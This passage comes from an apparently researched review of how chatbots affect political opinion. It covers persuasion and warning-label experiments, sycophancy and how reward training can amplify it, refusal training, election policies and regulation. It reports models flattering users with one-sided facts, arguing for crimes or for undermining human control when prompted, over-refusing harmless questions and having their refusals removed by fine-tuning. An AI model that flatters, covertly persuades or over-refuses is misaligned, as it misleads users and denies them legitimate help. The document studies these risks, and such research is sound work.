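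The researchers scored the discussions for quality, including how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations (SD) higher than those that had watched the video. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The advantage over written reflection was 0.27 SD, and the benefit was greatest in groups that included both supporters and opponents. The same language model ran the reflective chats and scored the discussions, so it might have rated participants too generously if they had picked up some of its phrasing. However, its scores agreed well with those of a different model and with human checks on 108 messages.

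### Chatbots that share the user's politics

All these experiments used chatbots designed to challenge people or help them reflect. An ordinary chatbot might instead give each user a version of their own politics. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, call this *ideological mimicry*. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, varied the political clues in each prompt and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

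Some pairs of questions differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The answers shifted by an average of 0.74 points toward the side the wording favored. Among the seven models with downloadable weights, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate was 4.2% for the three commercial models, mostly because of GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in fewer than 1%.

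Questions built on opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or helps the economy grow, produced a larger difference of 1.14 points. That difference is harder to interpret, since a model may just be discussing the assumption it was given.

The researchers also put a short biography of the user before neutral survey questions. Every model they could analyse gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals than to self-described conservatives, with gaps from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. These were single questions, and the effect may be larger in longer conversations. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research that found two to three times as much *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with the user) in arguments over several turns as in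 response to a direct question.

Mimicry could push people apart or pull them together, depending on how far a model's answers are from what people already think. Suppose a firm conservative stands at 1 on the five-point scale and a firm liberal at 5, and a model answers them with 3 and 4. Each answer is closer to the middle than the person who receives it, so both people might moderate. But if a self-described conservative and a self-described liberal both stood at 3.5, they would also get 3 and 4, and their views could drift apart. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test any effects on users.

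*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and regarded them as unbiased. The one-sided facts these chatbots supplied caused the change in attitudes, while their flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

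This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4 couldn't strengthen people's confidence. The studies used different models and topics, and one may have given people more one-sided facts than the other. It is too early to conclude either that agreement is harmless or that every agreeable chat radicalises people.

Someone who uses a chatbot as a search engine and asks how immigration strains public services will probably get a list of strains, while someone who asks how it helps the economy will probably get a list of benefits. Both lists can be accurate, but each person may mistake theirs for a summary of the evidence. A conventional search has the same weakness, but it usually shows several sources, one of which may disagree. These experiments didn't track people's own searches, so the size of this effect in ordinary use is unknown.

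### How approval could train agreement

Sycophancy can arise without anyone at the company wanting it. Suppose a user's message reveals a political view, and the model drafts two equally accurate answers, one of which agrees with the user. The user or a paid rater then picks the answer they think is better, and people tend to like agreement. In one of the studies summarised in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

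Let the agreeing answer win 55% of these comparisons. A standard reward model turns such choices into scores, and the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

score gap = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, usually with a penalty that stops the model from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the usual version of this method, the ideal result is:

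new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to e² ≈ 7.4, and the model now agrees 88% of the time. A slight preference among the raters has become a strong habit in the model.

Raters with different politics can still teach a chatbot to agree with its users. If liberals reward liberal answers and conservatives reward conservative ones, the two preferences cancel out, but the chatbot is still rewarded for agreeing with whoever wrote the prompt.

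*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) likewise attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to training on human feedback. But pretraining could produce some of the same behaviour, because web pages that say "illegal immigrants" tend to go on to express conservative views. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues couldn't tell which stage of training was responsible. Comparing the same model before and after each stage would help separate the causes.

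Repeated agreement can then make a user overconfident. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a user states a hunch, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In the model, even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can become falsely confident. As a simpler illustration, suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and thinks that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. Each endorsement doubles the odds the user gives the claim, so three endorsements, treated as independent, raise the user's confidence to 92%, even if the chatbot would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true and so provided no evidence for it.

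### More partisan and more polite on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects outside the laboratory. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's political leaning by its use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

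After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move the median author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became more civil. Their average toxicity, as scored by another model, fell enough to move a median comment to about the 20th percentile.

Wang and colleagues suggest that comments written with AI echoed the post they replied to, but in a polite tone. Most replies go to people with similar politics, so the echo would increase the distance between political groups while the politeness reduced hostility. This pattern fits what is known about sycophancy, but the evidence that AI caused it is weak. The researchers had to guess which comments involved AI, and their detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human. Three-quarters of the study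 period came before ChatGPT existed, so the detector must have mistaken many human comments for AI. Comparing comments from before and after ChatGPT's release doesn't require the detector, but it is reliable only if nothing else changed. The 2022 midterm elections fell in the same months. The researchers' tests suggest that the elections weren't the cause, but the shift still seems very large for a product that had been available for three months.

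### Do people start to think alike?

A few companies' models answer most of the questions people ask chatbots, and those models resemble one another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports similar results from a Danish test for voters, which placed every chatbot at the centre or to its left. If users gradually adopt these positions, public opinion will become more uniform and move to the left.

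Some chatbots are exceptions, and there may be more of them in future. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that Grok had changed with the politics of Washington while the other mainstream ones mostly hadn't. New chatbots on conservative websites are also dividing the market. If people choose a chatbot as they choose a newspaper, people on each side could come to think more alike while the two sides drift apart.

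Wording and reasons may converge even where positions don't. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that AI-written text has a less varied vocabulary than human text. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 made much the same arguments whether or not it tailored them to the reader, so tailoring may add little variety.

One way to measure variety is the *effective number* of arguments, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If letters to an official use ten arguments equally often, each has a share of 0.1 and the effective number is 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1²) = 10. Now suppose half the writers let a chatbot choose, and it always picks one of the same two arguments, equally often. Those two now have shares of 0.30 each and the other eight have 0.05 each:

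1 ÷ (2 × 0.30² + 8 × 0.05²) = 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

The effective number of arguments has halved, though all ten still appear and nobody has changed their position. An official who reads a sample of the letters is more likely to miss the rarer points, which only a few people may be in a position to make.

A model can also increase variety when instructed to. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a bot that followed a chatroom discussion, identified missing arguments and added them. In two randomised experiments, the bot widened the range of arguments, whether or not participants knew it was AI. The evidence for sameness is therefore stronger for models' default output than for what they can produce, and none of it shows that a population's political views have already converged.

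### Expert consensus or cheap control?

The philosopher Dan Williams expects chatbots to undo some of the effects of social media. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his claim that language models are "a technocratising force", which returns influence to experts. Social media lets anyone publish and rewards division, whereas AI companies train their models to give accurate and balanced answers. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* traces part of the argument to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who thinks chatbots will bring people's views of reality closer together.

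In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported that all the leading chatbots steer people away from the most extreme positions, Grok toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. This held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics, and the chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable by the standards of social science. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the data on people's views came from the Cooperative Election Study, which is an opinion survey, not an experiment with chatbots. The result is better evidence of the political leaning of chatbots' answers than of any change in what people believe.

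*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to make a darker forecast. In the model, a ruling group wants one of two policies, needs at least half the public on its side, and can pay to change opinion. Next year it may want the other policy. Suppose shifting 20% of the public costs as much as the policy is worth to the group. If support for the first policy is at 70% when the group switches to the second, it must pay that full amount to bring support down to 50%. If it has kept support at 50%, switching costs almost nothing. The group therefore benefits from a divided public, and cheaper persuasion lets it reach that division sooner.

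Competition can change the result. If a rival who wants the opposite policy will soon take power, that rival can easily win over a public split 50-50. The current rulers may then prefer to push support above 70%, where reversing it would cost the rival more than the rival would gain. Cheaper persuasion could make the public either more divided or more united.

Kunievsky's model measures polarisation by how evenly opinion is split, so a public divided 50–50 over a question nobody cares about counts as fully polarised. It also assumes that money can buy any amount of opinion change, but most shifts in real experiments are small or short-lived. The model is more useful for explaining why a government might want a divided public than for showing that chatbots could create one.

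The forecasts make different predictions that researchers could check:

| If chatbots mainly... | Researchers should see... |
|---|---|
| spread expert consensus | heavy users in every party moving toward expert views on factual questions, and fewer conspiracy beliefs |
| echo their users | different answers to the same question for users on the left and right, and heavy users in rival parties moving apart |
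| serve one powerful group | several chatbots changing their answers when that group's interests change, and support settling near 50% on policies it may want to reverse |
| serve rival groups in turn | large, stable majorities on issues where each group fears the other's return |

Current evidence supports parts of the top two rows. Chatbots' answers are mostly moderate but shift toward the user's views, and nobody has followed heavy users for long enough to see which matters more. Because people choose how much they use a chatbot, a convincing study would randomly give some of them free access for a year or more, then compare them with a group that had none on the distance between their views, their hostility toward the other side and the variety of their opinions.

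Little evidence supports the bottom two rows, and the prediction about even splits would be hard to test because close elections produce them anyway. A sudden change in the answers from several companies' chatbots would be stronger evidence. The forecasts of consensus and control could both come true, since a few models that give most people the same expert view could later give them a different one.

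## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how well do they work?

Developers can train chatbots to behave differently, operators can limit how people use them, outsiders can check what the chatbots write, lawmakers can set rules, and readers can learn to be more careful. Researchers know most about the measures aimed at readers, because an experiment can compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't. Most evidence on the other measures shows that a model passes a test or that a company has a rule, not that people's opinions shift less as a result.

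### Labels and warnings for readers

Lawmakers have often proposed labelling AI-written messages. People tend to rate human writing as more trustworthy, so a label might make them more sceptical. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

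The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Adding an AI label changed this by 0.1 points (interval −1.7 to 2.0), although almost 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views, and the messages relied on evidence, which may be equally convincing whoever presents it.

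*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes a similar test in conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used the information instruction from the UK trials. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner during it. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group recognised that they were talking to an AI.

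A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and had a lower opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they didn't end the conversation sooner. Showing people the instructions is close to Breakey's sunlight test for rational manipulation, and about half of the effect remained when they saw them.

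Such a notice works only if the operator is honest about its instructions, whereas a general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a few sentences explaining that language models can have goals other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their opinions by 1.8 points. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

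Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. The 48% is an average of percentages across topics. In points, warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. That shift varied so much between experiments that neither figure is precise. Some of it may also have had nothing to do with the arguments, because there was no control group that discussed an unrelated subject. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

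Warnings about bias can also make accurate arguments less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot argued for the economists' view and was instructed not to invent evidence. Telling participants that AI systems may have some bias, despite efforts to balance them, had no detectable effect on persuasion, but warning them that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing political party reduced it by 23%.

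Adding details about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the warning increased the reduction to 28%. With this stronger warning, the share of people who gave up the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. Democrats saw Altman pictured with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi. The photographs and details were genuine, yet they supported opposite conclusions about the same company. A politician could use this method to discredit any chatbot whose answers are inconvenient.

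| What people learned beforehand | Source | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| They were talking to an AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | None detected |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | About −50% |
| Someone can prompt AI to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | About −48% |
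| AI may have some bias | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| This AI favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% to −28% |

The notices that worked gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot's motives. But none of these experiments tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A warning that halved belief in both a false claim and its correction would leave readers no better informed. The effect may also wear off if people see the same notice every day.

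### Training models to be fair, or to refuse

A developer can instead change what the chatbot writes. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards even-handed answers to political questions during post-training and repeats the principle in the system prompt of every Claude app conversation. This training affects only default answers, since an operator can still ask for a partisan assistant. Even a chatbot trained for accuracy can mislead people with true but one-sided facts.

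A stricter measure is to train the model to refuse certain requests, but a student preparing for a debate and a propagandist may ask for the same essay. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. It went from refusing 9% of them to refusing 85%, but it also refused 74% of a standard set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2%.

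The researchers then added pairs of similar requests to the training data, one manipulative and one legitimate. In a test on new pairs, refusals of legitimate requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of manipulative ones fell only from 92% to 88%.

Even the better model could annoy many users, because most political requests are legitimate. If 10 out of 1,000 requests were manipulative, then at those rates the model would correctly refuse about 9 of them and wrongly refuse about 41 of the 990 legitimate ones. The true number of wrong refusals would probably be lower, because the researchers wrote the test's legitimate requests to resemble manipulative ones. Somebody also has to decide what counts as manipulation. López-Ávila and colleagues think the definition should depend on the product, so a civics tutor and a government assistant might refuse different requests.

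Anthropic tests Claude on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations with someone running an influence operation, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively. At Opus 4.7's 6% failure rate, an operator who made ten independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the account through monitoring.

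Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human help. The newest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that a real operation would still need substantial human direction.

### Will a model argue for a harmful cause?

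Most persuasion trials measure whether a chatbot succeeds in persuading people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead measures whether it tries, which avoids exposing real people to arguments for terrorism. The study prompted models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom, and used another model to judge whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Many leading models argued for serious crimes when simply prompted to. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in around 30% of cases on the worst topics.

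After the researchers reported their results to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme causes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that this improvement didn't carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, which complied with almost every request. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none on the extreme topics. Gemini attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason less before answering, and 25% when set to reason more.

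A good score on this test is weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary politics. In 2025 most models argued for either side of controversial questions, as a debating aid should. The newer GPT and Claude models still refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for undermining human control of AI.

Refusals also complicate comparisons of how persuasive models are. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests and moves opinion by 10 points when it complies. Its average effect is 6 points if researchers count refusals as zero and 10 if they leave them out. The 6-point figure describes the product as sold, while the 10-point figure describes the effect someone might get by bypassing its safeguards. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers have no common rule for counting refusals, and that five of the seven academic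 studies it adapted don't mention them.

### Why refusals do little about open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it. Retraining can easily remove refusals because the model is already able to produce the forbidden text. Dalmiere and colleagues began their persuasion experiment with a Llama model that had already lost most of its refusals. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial model, GPT-4o, on harmful examples, and it then almost never refused to argue for a harmful cause.

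An operator may not need to retrain a model to make it argue for conspiracy theories. In a small reproduction of the FAR.AI test, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models did so in 85% to 100% of cases. An operator doesn't need a very large model either. In the UK trials, researchers made a small model much more persuasive, though with a commercial model's help.

A company that offers a chatbot through its own website can watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix a safeguard that fails, but it can't do this once people have their own copies of the model. Refusals by commercial models still make casual misuse harder and push some operators toward tools that take more skill to run. Against a capable operator, the more useful defences act on the accounts, phone numbers and advertisements that carry the text to readers, because someone using an open model still has to find an audience.

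### Company rules for elections

Companies also set rules for people who use their models openly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, bans political advertisements on ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's products for mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* says the messaging ban covers campaign chatbots that talk to the public and personalised texts to groups of voters, even if a person reviews each text. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to plan events, analyse polls or draft a speech.

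These rules would forbid an assistant like the one that texted voters in Wisconsin. Anthropic focuses on deception instead. It bans deceptive campaigns, fake content intended to influence political debate, and false information about voting. But in its election test, it counts writing campaign material as a legitimate request.

OpenAI's approach is easier to enforce, because investigators can detect mass messaging without judging whether an argument is fair. But the rule depends on scale and automation, so it bars sending an accurate text message to 10,000 voters but allows a one-sided speech. OpenAI says it set the limits to give society more time to adapt. They may be harder on a campaign with few volunteers than on one that can pay staff to write.

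OpenAI's rules aren't entirely clear either. Tech Policy Press notes that the company's formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while its election statement permits some. The threat reports show that OpenAI enforces its policies, but it hasn't published an estimate of how much banned campaigning it misses. A campaign that loses access can also switch to another company's model or an open one.

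### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Leading developers also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The company would rely instead on its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

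*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. One critic told Fortune that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. Both were partly right. Evidence from use suggests that ordinary persuasion is less dangerous than the harms safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but a rule about how people may use a model doesn't require the company to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

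OpenAI has since returned to the subject in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks with their own tiers. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names the same four, which may explain the change.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's revision that year by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind described the level as exploratory in March 2026 and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier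 Safety Framework* that April.

Such a level is only as useful as the test for it. Google compares people who talk to a model with people who get the same information without AI, and measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported more manipulation attempts but no evidence of greater success. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but the test was too small to tell whether this was chance. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

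### Audits and open training data

A company's own tests can't reassure people who distrust the company. Users are also poor at detecting bias. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instructions made the assistant seem only slightly more biased to them.

Outsiders could instead send every major chatbot the same political questions each week and publish the changes. The tests need repeating because, as happened with Gemini, one version's good result doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs of opposing requests and finds that a model treats 95% of them even-handedly. A drop to 90% after an update would be about three times the standard error of the difference, so it would be unlikely to be chance.

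A narrow change is much harder to detect. If a hidden instruction affects only answers about one candidate, and two of the 500 pairs mention that candidate, the overall score can fall by at most 0.4 points. Auditors would need to ask many questions about each contest, or already suspect a problem with answers about a particular candidate. They would also have to test the app that the public uses, with its system prompt.

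Anthropic has published its test method and questions for others to use, and is working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression. Publishing a test helps outsiders check the results, but it also lets developers train their models to do well on those questions. Auditors could reduce that problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

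Audits can detect a slant without explaining it. Ceron and colleagues want laws to require openness about training data, so that researchers can monitor which political positions it favours. The EU AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, but researchers could not use a summary to count the documents for and against a policy. Disclosing all the training data would raise problems of privacy, copyright and trade secrets, and would not reveal the system prompt.

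### What the law covers

No single law regulates political persuasion by chatbots. These are the main rules and proposals as of December 2026:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are talking to an AI | Applies since August 2026 |
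| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Identifying political advertisements, their sponsors and how they target people | Applies since October 2025 |
| US order on "woke AI" | AI that federal agencies buy | Signed July 2025 |
| US Senate bill S. 1213 | Deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates | Proposed |
| US Senate bill S. 2346 | Voluntary AI guidelines for election offices | Proposed |
| California's bot law | Bots that hide what they are to influence a vote or a sale | Applies since July 2019 |

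Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on manipulation, but it applies only if a technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that secretly invents evidence might meet the first condition, but one that lists fifteen true facts and omits the rest probably wouldn't. It is also unclear whether voting for a different party counts as harm. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a single conversation often mixes rational and manipulative persuasion, so a court would have difficulty separating the two.

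Article 50 is clearer, but it requires the kind of notice that made no difference to persuasion in the British experiment. The notice still gives people information they may want, and it could matter more on social media, where readers may not know that a machine wrote a post. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests borrowing from the political advertising regulation, which doesn't govern chatbots but makes sponsors identify themselves and explain how they use personal data to choose an audience. A similar rule for chatbots would require operators to disclose what they had instructed a chatbot to argue for, and regulators would need a way to check those disclosures.

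American federal law does less to reduce the risk. OpenAI supports both Senate bills, but they will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Neither would affect a chatbot that makes a truthful, one-sided case. Two 2023 bills to require labels on AI-generated content never passed. California's bot law deals with concealed identity, so a chatbot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant complies, however one-sided its arguments are.

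Stronger rules face a free-speech objection. Constitutions protect political argument more firmly than most speech, and campaigns have always been free to leave out their opponents' best points. A law against one-sided answers would restrict honest campaigners as well as hidden ones, and would let officials decide which omissions matter. Courts have blocked narrower laws. In October 2024, for example, a federal judge cited free speech in suspending most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A duty to disclose instructions would leave everyone free to argue, but campaigns might still challenge it, because in the British experiment disclosure reduced the campaign's influence and people's goodwill toward it.

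Another problem with rules that require neutrality is that someone has to define it. The American order on federal purchases names diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI, Fortune reports. Its definition of neutrality is therefore based on one side's complaint, and a later president could base a new definition on the other side's. In December 2025 the government said it would make vendors measure political bias, according to a Reuters report cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison. Measuring bias requires deciding which answers count as neutral. Ceron and colleagues found it hard even to distinguish neutral political text from text with no politics in it, since changing a few words can turn a description of a tax system into a criticism of it.

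Regulators can check for some kinds of political bias without deciding where the political centre lies. For example, an inspector with access to a chatbot's system prompt can see whether it contains an instruction to favour a candidate. Inspecting the prompt wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training, which someone would still have to find by comparing the chatbot's answers.
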